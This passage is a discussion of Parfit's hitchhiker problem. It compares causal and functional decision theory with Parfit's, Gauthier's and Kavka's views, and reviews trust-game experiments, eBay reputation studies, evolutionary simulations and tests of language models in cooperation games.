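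Barta considers the two kinds of explanation equivalent in observed behaviour, and prefers the unusual decision rule because it doesn't assume that the hitchhiker cares about Omega. But they are equivalent only while the driver can read him. If she can't, a man who hates breaking promises still pays, while a man whose rule takes account of being read has no reason to. Neither history settles what the selfish hitchhiker of the original problem should do, because he doesn't mind breaking promises.

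### Does the driver reward irrationality?

Causal theorists accept that men who would pay do better with a driver who can tell whether they will pay, but deny that this makes paying rational. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box ask those who take both, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" A common answer is that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. By the same reasoning, the driver gives lifts to men who will act irrationally in town by paying. Among the men who get there, those who keep the fare end up better off than those who pay.

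Neal supports this answer by describing predictors who could actually exist. They group people by ordinary facts such as birthplace and height, then convince a sample from each group that the choice is real and record how many take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who randomises suitably can then be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

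The same two groups of hitchhikers show how being richer can mislead. A driver who knows only which group a man belongs to drives past the first group and stops for the second, where the chance of payment is above 1/3.

| Group | Share of all hitchhikers | Share who would pay | What a payer gets | What a defaulter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 20% | 55% | 7 | 10 |

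Across both groups, men who would pay average 5.1 and men who would default average 1.1. But no man would have changed whether he got a lift by deciding differently. A follower of FDT also keeps the fare here if his group doesn't depend on his decision. So it isn't enough to point out that payers do better on average.

Neal makes a similar point about health. Suppose you notice that people who make decisions you consider rational get cancer more often than people who don't, perhaps because one gene affects both decision-making and cancer risk. You wouldn't try to avoid cancer by deciding badly. If a healthy person asked why you were dying when you were so smart, you could reply that you had the gene through no fault of your own.

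That reply is less convincing from a hitchhiker whom an accurate driver has refused. She left him behind because he himself would not have paid in town, and he could have got the lift without belonging to a different group or having different genes. The causal theorist can agree and still insist that once a man has reached town, keeping the fare doesn't cause him to lose the lift.

Neal thinks a predictor could be right almost every time only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail, and that the simulated person would be conscious. Someone deciding whether to take one box or two then can't know whether he is the real person or the simulation. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in it, so even causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking one box.

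The argument carries over to the hitchhiker. If he is the real man in town, paying costs him 3. If he is a simulation run in the desert, paying causes the driver to pick up the real man, which is worth at least 7 to that man. If he wants the real man to do well whether or not he is that man himself, he should pay when he thinks it at least 30% likely that he is simulated. There is at least one simulated man in town for every real one, so he should normally think it at least 50% likely.

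If the driver runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority, the hitchhiker can do slightly better by randomising. Paying 93% of the time would earn him an average of about 7.11, compared with 7 for always paying. In Newcomb's problem, Neal finds that the best policy against three simulations is to take one box about 99.98% of the time, for an expected gain of eight cents.

This defence gives a follower of CDT a reason to pay a driver who predicts by detailed simulation, but only if the simulation is conscious. If it had no experiences, Neal thinks we should treat it like prediction from groups. The hitchhiker would then keep the fare, although the driver predicted him just as well and would have left him behind for the same reason. A causal theorist can defend this difference because only a conscious simulation makes the hitchhiker unsure whether he is the simulation. But a driver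 like Ekman, who reads faces, doesn't simulate anyone in that way, so in the usual story CDT still recommends keeping the fare.

Neal also explains why some people take one box even when the predictor relies on groups. They don't know which of many possible causes connects their choice with the prediction, and this uncertainty tempts them to reason as if their choice could affect the prediction. He thinks that if they knew the exact causes, they would clearly see that they should take both boxes. This can't fully explain why people want the hitchhiker to pay, since he already knows that he got the lift. A causal theorist may still need the debunking argument to explain that.

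### Parfit's island

Parfit would separate what kind of person the hitchhiker should become from what he should do in town. If the hitchhiker could make himself trustworthy before he met the driver, it would be rational to do so. But once he was in town, paying would still be worse for him and therefore irrational. Parfit calls acting on such a disposition "rational irrationality".

Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his example, he is on a desert island with a man who has a bomb and has visibly made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so the man can force Parfit to work for him. It would be rational for Parfit to become someone who visibly ignores threats. Suppose he does this, but the man fails to notice and threatens him anyway. If Parfit now ignores the threat, they will both die, and he thinks ignoring it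 would clearly be irrational.

The example is persuasive, but on the island the disposition has failed to do what Parfit acquired it for. The hitchhiker's disposition got him the lift, and even after paying he is better off than he would have been without that disposition.

### Plans that leave you better off

David Gauthier uses this difference in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). In *Morals by Agreement*, he had argued that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, which causes trouble in cases like Parfit's. In the later article, he instead proposes a test for plans, in which an agent should ask at each step whether continuing will leave him better off than he could have expected to be if he had never adopted the plan.

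Suppose the driver can read the hitchhiker perfectly. A hitchhiker who pays ends up with 7, and he would have ended up with nothing if he had never planned to pay, so he should carry on and pay. On the island, someone who ignores the threat would die, but he would be alive if he had never decided to ignore threats, so he should give in. Gauthier can therefore agree with Parfit about the island and disagree with him about the hitchhiker.

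His test also treats promises differently from threats. Suppose a driver stops only because she plans to take any defaulter to court, which would cost her 5 and recover nothing. If the hitchhiker defaults anyway, suing him would leave her at −6. Without the plan, she would have driven past and had 0, so by his test she should drop the threat. A follower of UDT might carry it out if such threats deter enough people. The test also rules out paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, because someone who pays after the coin lands heads is $100 worse off than if he had never planned to pay.

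When drivers read only the record, the result of Gauthier's test depends on which plans the hitchhiker compares. The man who owes the fare for his eleventh and last lift ends up with 77 if he pays every time. If he had planned never to pay, he would have got one free lift, worth 10, and no more. So paying the last fare passes the test. But a plan to pay ten times and keep the last fare also passes, and a selfish man would have preferred it from the start.

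A causal theorist will object to this comparison because the hitchhiker can no longer choose never to have made a plan once he is in town. He can pay and have 7, or keep the fare and have 10, and it is hard to see why he should settle for 7 because it is more than 0. Gauthier replies that people who make the comparison can sincerely assure others that they will keep their word, and so lead better lives. Parfit would see that only as another reason to become such a person.

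### The toxin

Gregory Kavka's (1983) toxin puzzle raises the same disagreement in a case where nobody has done anyone a favour. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and if you pass, the money is in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You aren't allowed to arrange an outside incentive to drink it, such as a bet that you will.

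By the afternoon, you already have the money or have missed your chance, so you seem to have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that if you foresee this at midnight, you can't intend to drink, however much you want to. People can intend only what they think they will have some reason to do.

By Gauthier's test, you should drink, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. FDT's advice depends on how closely the intention is connected with the later act. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, and half of the people who wouldn't drink pass the scan anyway. Then it is worth being someone who drinks after passing if that raises your chance of passing to at least 50.5%. If you could form the intention just as well while being sure to abandon it in the morning, FDT would recommend not drinking.

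The toxin puzzle could help test where our feelings about the hitchhiker come from. If we want him to pay because we have learned to repay favours, we should feel much less inclined to drink the toxin, since nobody loses money if we don't. If the feeling comes from someone reading our intentions, we should feel about as inclined to drink as to pay.

### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT gives bad advice to people who are already in trouble. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to expose a man's indiscretion. The man can pay a small amount or refuse and be ruined. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. But this man's blackmailer has already approached him. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should address what to do in the situation one is in, and that whether it would be better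 to be another kind of person is a separate question.

A defender of FDT can reply that people who would refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed. Suppose a victim loses 1 by paying and 10 by refusing and being ruined. If blackmailers approach 90% of those who would pay and 5% of those who would refuse, the payers lose 0.9 on average and the refusers lose 0.5. That is a good reason to be someone who would refuse, but a refuser who is blackmailed anyway still loses 10 when he could have lost 1. The hitchhiker is in a better position, because he has already benefited from being someone who would pay.

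In Schwarz's other example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A son who followed CDT would not have children and would be much happier.

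*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* explains parental care in a similar way. Natural selection corresponds to the driver, and parents exist only because their own ancestors cared for children even though doing so left them worse off. Barta presents this as a reason to think such care can be a self-interested person's best choice. Schwarz treats similar reasoning as a reason to reject FDT.

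Like the hitchhiker, the son has already received the benefit when he decides. But the driver predicted what the hitchhiker would do, whereas the father only made his own choice. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the son, and having children would reduce that by 3. If he thinks there is a chance *r* that his father's decision came from the same function as his own, having children is worth 7 to him and not having them is worth 10(1 − *r*). FDT therefore recommends having children only if *r* is at least 0.3. Most sons could reasonably think *r* is lower, but a follower of FDT who was confident that the two decisions were connected in this way would have to accept that he should have children.

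### Cases that separate the two explanations

In every row of the table, the hitchhiker knows this is his last lift and nobody will hear about it. The theories of choice then differ only if the driver can read him. The two explanations of our feelings also differ in other cases. If the feeling comes from repeated dealings, it should be stronger where people seem likely to meet again, whether or not anyone can read them. It should depend instead on how readable the hitchhiker is if it comes from being read.

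| The last lift | CDT | FDT | Urge to pay if it comes from repeated dealings | Urge to pay if it comes from being read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable man, strange country | Keep the fare | Keep the fare | Weaker | Weak |
| Unreadable man, home town | Keep the fare | Keep the fare | Strong | Weak |
| Readable man, strange country | Keep the fare | Pay | Weaker | Strong |
| Readable man, home town | Keep the fare | Pay | Strong | Strong |

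The middle two rows are the useful ones because the explanations give different predictions there. An ordinary dislike of breaking promises would create a strong urge to pay in all four rows, so it would help to leave out the promise. Even then, the contrast between home and abroad might be small. In the simulations by Delton and colleagues, how easily agents could recognise a one-off encounter accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how generous they became. The benefits of cooperation and the length of repeated dealings mattered far more.

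Knowing where the feeling that one should pay comes from wouldn't decide between CDT and FDT. If it comes from repeated dealings, a defender of FDT can still argue that hitchhikers who would pay a driver who can read them are the ones who get lifts. Parfit can still call the feeling useful but irrational if it comes from other people's ability to read us.

A cleaner comparison would change what the hitchhiker learns after he reaches town. Suppose the driver tells him that she never looked at him and stopped because a coin landed heads. If he believes her, FDT now agrees with CDT that he should keep the fare. The news doesn't affect whether they will meet again, so if it removed most of his urge to pay, repeated dealings would be a poor explanation of that urge. Suppose instead that he had thought he might see her again, and she tells him that she is emigrating tonight. That doesn't change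 how well she read him in the desert, so if this news removed the urge, her ability to read him would be a poor explanation of it.

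## What have experiments and simulations found?

Economists have studied the hitchhiker's situation for decades as the *trust game*. One player, the trustor, decides whether to entrust money to the other, the trustee. If she does, there is more money to divide, and the trustee is free to return some of it or keep it all. The trustor is in the driver's position and the trustee in the hitchhiker's.

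In most of these experiments, the trustor sees either the trustee's past acts or nothing, so we know much more about drivers who judge a hitchhiker by past behavior than about those who can detect the hitchhiker's disposition.

### Lending with a known last round

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the kind of reputation-building that Kreps and Wilson had predicted. A lender chose whether to lend, and a borrower then chose whether to repay. Everyone knew the game would last eight rounds. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but there was a small, known chance that a borrower's payoffs made repaying better for him, which put him in the role of the committed payer.

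After many repetitions of the eight rounds, people played roughly as the theory predicts. Borrowers who would have gained by keeping the money still repaid it in the early rounds, and kept it more often towards the end. However, they repaid more often, and continued repaying for longer, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggest that lenders brought their own belief, a "homemade" prior, into the laboratory. The behaviour makes sense if lenders saw an extra 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay.

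With eight trips and a 1% chance that a man is a committed payer, an opportunist is certain to pay only on the first three trips. If drivers put the chance 17 percentage points higher, at 18%, he is certain to pay on the first six.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's when they used the same payoffs. When they changed what borrowers earned, players responded systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade priors couldn't explain this response, and a prior of the size Camerer and Weigelt had estimated didn't fit the new data.

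The theory predicts that near the end of the hitchhiker's trips, drivers should stop with probability *c*/*V*, so if the lift were worth 6 to him instead of 10, they should stop 50% of the time instead of 30%. He should pay just as often as before, because his rate of payment only has to keep drivers indifferent between stopping and driving on. Most people would probably expect him to pay less often because he has less to gain from later lifts, and drivers to become more careful. So people do build reputations when the end is near, but probably not by making the model's calculation.

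### Strangers, records and fixed partners

Bohnet and Huck (2004), in *Repetition and Reputation*, compared the main ways of meeting a partner in a single experiment with 312 people. If the trustor stayed out, she got 50 cents and the trustee got 10. If she trusted him and he honoured her trust, she got 80 and he got 40. If he exploited it, she got 30 and he got 90. Measured relative to the payoffs from staying out, this is the hitchhiker problem with *V* = 80, *c* = 50 and *k* = 20. The trustor breaks even by trusting him if there is a 40% chance that he will honour her trust.

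In the first ten rounds, one group met a random partner each round and knew nothing about that person. A second group also met random partners, but trustors saw how each trustee had behaved before. A third group kept the same partner for all ten rounds. In the last ten rounds, everyone met random partners and saw no records. All participants knew this plan from the start.

| Conditions in rounds 1 to 10 | Trusted, rounds 1–10 | Honoured, rounds 1–10 | Trusted, rounds 11–20 | Honoured, rounds 11–20 |
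|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 32% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| Strangers with records | 43% | 55% | 19% | 18% |
| Same partner | 59% | 61% | 32% | 28% |

In the first ten rounds, trustors lost about 5 cents on average when they trusted a stranger without a record. They gained about 7.5 cents when the stranger had a record and about 10.5 cents when they trusted a fixed partner. Trustees were almost as honest when they had a record as when they had a fixed partner. Records had less effect on trustors, and the rise in trust from 32% to 43% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Bohnet and Huck suggest that people find the benefits of a record system harder to see than those of meeting the same person again, and may be too pessimistic about such a system.

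When the records disappeared, honesty fell from 55% to 18%, the same as among people who had never had records. Bohnet and Huck also checked whether a trustee's conduct in the first ten rounds predicted his conduct in the last ten. It did for strangers without records, who had nothing to gain from honesty in either half, but there was practically no relation in the other two groups. So if a hitchhiker built up a clean record while it was earning him lifts, a driver can infer little from it about what he will do on his last one.

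People who had kept the same partner were somewhat more honest afterwards, at 28%. Bohnet and Huck think close dealings may make people genuinely more trustworthy. The evidence is weak, since the simple comparisons with the other groups aren't significant at the usual 5% level.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) made a similar comparison in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, using an experimental market modelled on online trading. Feedback about sellers substantially improved efficiency, but it created a public-goods problem that was absent when the same people kept trading with each other. A buyer who tries an unknown seller bears the risk alone but informs other buyers, as did the driver who tested a man with one default. In *Trust among Internet Traders*, published the same year, they reported that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy was not enough to sustain trade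 without a feedback system.

### What a name was worth on eBay

On eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller sends the goods, so the seller is in the hitchhiker's position. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established dealer in vintage postcards sell matched batches of cards, one under his usual name and the other under new names created for the experiment. Because the same man sold similar goods in both cases, the comparison largely isolates the value of his track record.

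Buyers were willing to pay the established name more, by 8.1% of the selling price. Assuming a cheated buyer loses everything she paid, this is roughly what we would expect if buyers thought a newcomer about 8 percentage points more likely to cheat them. Newcomers could still sell their cards because buyers could offer them less. A driver with a fixed fare can only stop or drive on, so a similar doubt could leave the hitchhiker without a lift.

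An earlier draft by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) describes a second experiment, which compared new seller names with and without negative ratings. One or two negative ratings had no effect on the price, even though these sellers had few positive ones. This is surprising if buyers reason like the drivers in the earlier example, who lowered their estimate from 55% to 28% after one default. Perhaps buyers already distrusted newcomers so much that a negative rating made little difference, or some may not have looked at the ratings. The second-highest bidder largely sets the price in such an auction, so two bidders who ignore the ratings can keep the price up even if everyone else bids less.

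### A robot that never forgives

When someone defaults in these experiments, it is hard to tell whether he doubts that honesty will bring him more trade or doesn't see where his interest lies. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the first possibility in *Facing the Grim Truth*. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program that cooperated until they defected, then defected for the rest of the game. They knew this, and the screen reminded them each round what the program was about to do. They also had little reason to be generous to a program.

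A person earned 75 points a round if both cooperated, 30 if both defected, and 120 for defecting while the program cooperated. The first defection gained the person 45 points immediately but lost them 45 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is better when 45δ/(1 − δ) is more than 45, which means δ is above 0.5. As with drivers who exclude a defaulter forever, the best plan is to cooperate in every round or in none.

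In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 such games, with δ between 0.1 and 0.7. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice in all 48 decisions, and about a tenth of each group got at least 42 right. In a later laboratory group that mostly played longer games, 3% made no mistakes.

People responded to the incentives, cooperating more when the future was worth more. In the first round, 10% of students cooperated when δ was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. Among the online workers, the figures were 26% and 74%. But more than half of each group also cooperated when δ was 0.4, although the future was then worth slightly too little for cooperating to earn them more than defecting.

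Just over half of each group also cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the program could no longer respond to their cooperation. Others cooperated at first, then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing". End-timing became more common as people gained experience, even though the chance of another round never changed and so no round was a better time to defect than any other. A hitchhiker would be doing the same if he paid for five lifts and then refused to pay for the sixth because he felt sure it would be his last.

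Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who don't fully grasp the problem fall back on what usually works outside the laboratory. Consistent with this, people's general patience was related to cooperation in the first round only among those who scored low on a test of reflective thinking. This gives some support to the idea that people bring habits from ordinary repeated dealings into situations where those habits don't apply. Delton and colleagues also raised this idea with their simulations.

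When another round was unlikely, between a tenth and a quarter of people cooperated with a computer program, and surely few of them did so out of kindness. In Bohnet and Huck's trust game, between 18% and 30% of trustees honoured a stranger's trust when doing so could not affect their record. The games are different, but some of the apparent honesty in the trust game may be error.

### Can people tell without a record?

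Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, reported the best-known evidence that people can judge who will cooperate. Small groups talked for up to half an hour. Each person then played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others, choosing privately whether to cooperate and predicting what the other player would do. The predictions were more accurate than chance. Since some groups could discuss the game and make promises, the players may have learned more from what people said than from their faces.

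Research on lie detection is less encouraging. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments in which people judged whether statements were true, without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies.

Suppose the driver judges honesty no better than this, and stops if she believes a man who says he will pay. With a fare of 3, an honest man averages 0.61 × 7, or about 4.3, while a liar averages 0.53 × 10, or 5.3. Under both FDT and CDT, the man should therefore keep the money, though under FDT he should pay if the fare were below about 1.3. With Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes, even this small difference in how often the two men are believed would be enough for FDT to recommend paying.

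A driver whose judgement is this poor has a reason to act on her impression only if, based on what she already knows, the man's chance of paying is between about 30% and 38%.

Those figures may understate how well the driver could predict whether the hitchhiker will pay if she had spent a long drive with him or questioned him closely. They may also overstate it, since a man who means to pay and later changes his mind would pass even a perfect lie detector.

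### Letting the theories compete

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper argues that people can partly read each other. Poker players, for example, would have no reason to study their opponents' faces if those faces revealed nothing. Topper assumes this ability without testing it and uses simulations to examine which kind of agent spreads.

The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect (representing CDT) and agents that follow FDT. Before each game, an agent receives a signal that correctly identifies its partner's type 90% of the time.

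The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the partner as another FDT agent. Their expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In each generation the program copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%. High earners were more likely to be copied, and low earners were more likely to be removed. FDT agents came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and did exactly as well as CDT agents. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to take over.

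FDT also spread when CDT agents started as the great majority, but only because a few agents changed type at random in each generation. Without these mutations, the population stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. At that ratio, FDT agents rarely met each other and gained nothing from being willing to cooperate.

The second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with 1,000 in one box, 10,000 or nothing in the other, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread very quickly. Topper then drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random for six more runs. FDT quickly dominated in three of them, where the least accurate predictor was right 69% of the time.

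In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the agents guess at random. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and CDT agents guess 23.68. FDT agents eventually make up about 78% of the population.

The set-up explains much of this. The CDT agents lose the guessing game because the program makes them leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, which Topper admits makes them rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to predict that others like it will guess as it does. If the CDT agents had predicted this, both types would have guessed 20 and tied.

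In the simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, no agent can fake the signal. If a new type always defected but looked like an FDT agent 90% of the time, it would average 9.4 a game in a population of FDT agents, who would average about 6.7 with each other. The new type would spread until the signal was worthless, and the FDT agents would then stop cooperating. Whether real people can fake trustworthiness that well is an empirical question, but the simulations assume an answer.

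The FDT agents' success also doesn't depend on using FDT, because selection favours the behaviour, whatever reasoning produces it. A simpler agent that cooperated whenever the signal showed its own type would have done just as well in the first game. In the second, an agent that always left the 1,000 behind would have matched the FDT agents whenever FDT recommends leaving it. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would also have done well in the same test.

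### Inferring motives from acts

Topper's agents see a signal and keep no records. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe agents that have only records but use them to work out what others want. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" adds other people's payoffs to its own, weighted by how likely it thinks they are to be Reciprocators too. With one other person involved, it maximises

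own payoff + *B* × the other's payoff,

where *B* is that probability. It starts at 0.5 and changes by Bayes's rule as the agent watches what others do.

Suppose Alice could pay 1 to give Bob 3, but keeps her money. If Bob has done nothing to her, he concludes that she is probably selfish. If he has just refused to help her, she may be a Reciprocator who now has a low opinion of him, so he learns much less about whether she is selfish. Bob therefore has to estimate what Alice believes about him. This solves the problem with simply counting defections, which treats a justified refusal like any other.

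The simulations vary the number of people affected, the available acts, and their costs and benefits, so no two interactions are alike. Agents sometimes do something they didn't intend. Reciprocators spread both when the same agents kept meeting and when agents met only once but others could watch. They also outcompeted simple strategies such as copying a partner's last move, and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions. They quickly recognised selfish agents but had more trouble telling other Reciprocators from agents who are kind to everybody.

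A driver and a hitchhiker of this type would behave like the two superrational people who chose a rule before knowing their roles. The driver would stop if *B* was at least 0.1, but the hitchhiker would pay only if the fare was worth more to her than it cost him. The agents behave this way because they care about each other, so their success can't show that a selfish man should pay.

### Language models as players

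In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including a simultaneous-move version of the trust game. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when they kept the same partner. With changing partners, they averaged 0.32 when they saw a record of each partner's recent acts, and 0.23 when they also saw whom those partners had been dealing with. The models don't seem to have treated the records as either evidence or a threat. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, and they cooperated more when further rounds were less likely. Unlike Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agents, these models apparently couldn't benefit from seeing past acts in context.

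*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to superrationality by telling nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and its reasoning often treated the other player's choice as independent of its own, as a causal theorist would. Some of the cooperation had little to do with good reasons, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said they came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about how anyone will play.

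### Why the payoffs don't settle the argument

Defenders of CDT and FDT can accept every number in the simulation of Newcomb's problem and still disagree about which comparison matters. FDT agents earn more over all their games, but among agents who see two full boxes, those who follow CDT leave with 11,000 and those who follow FDT with 10,000. The same disagreement arises over hitchhikers who have reached town. Topper hopes that an evolutionary contest can settle the matter better than philosophical argument, but running more generations would only make the averages more precise.

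How people actually choose doesn't answer the question either. Kundu and colleagues propose a rule that predicts fairly well how several models respond to similarity, but they doubt they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow it. A causal decision theorist who saw the similarity as mere correlation would defect at any similarity score.

Almost everyone played badly against the unforgiving program. Duffy and colleagues could call those choices mistakes because the best policy follows from the payoffs and the chance of another round, and all the decision theories agree on it. The theories disagree about what would count as a mistake for a man in town who owes his last fare to a driver who read him correctly. If every participant in an experiment paid her, a causal theorist could still say that each of them had wasted 3.
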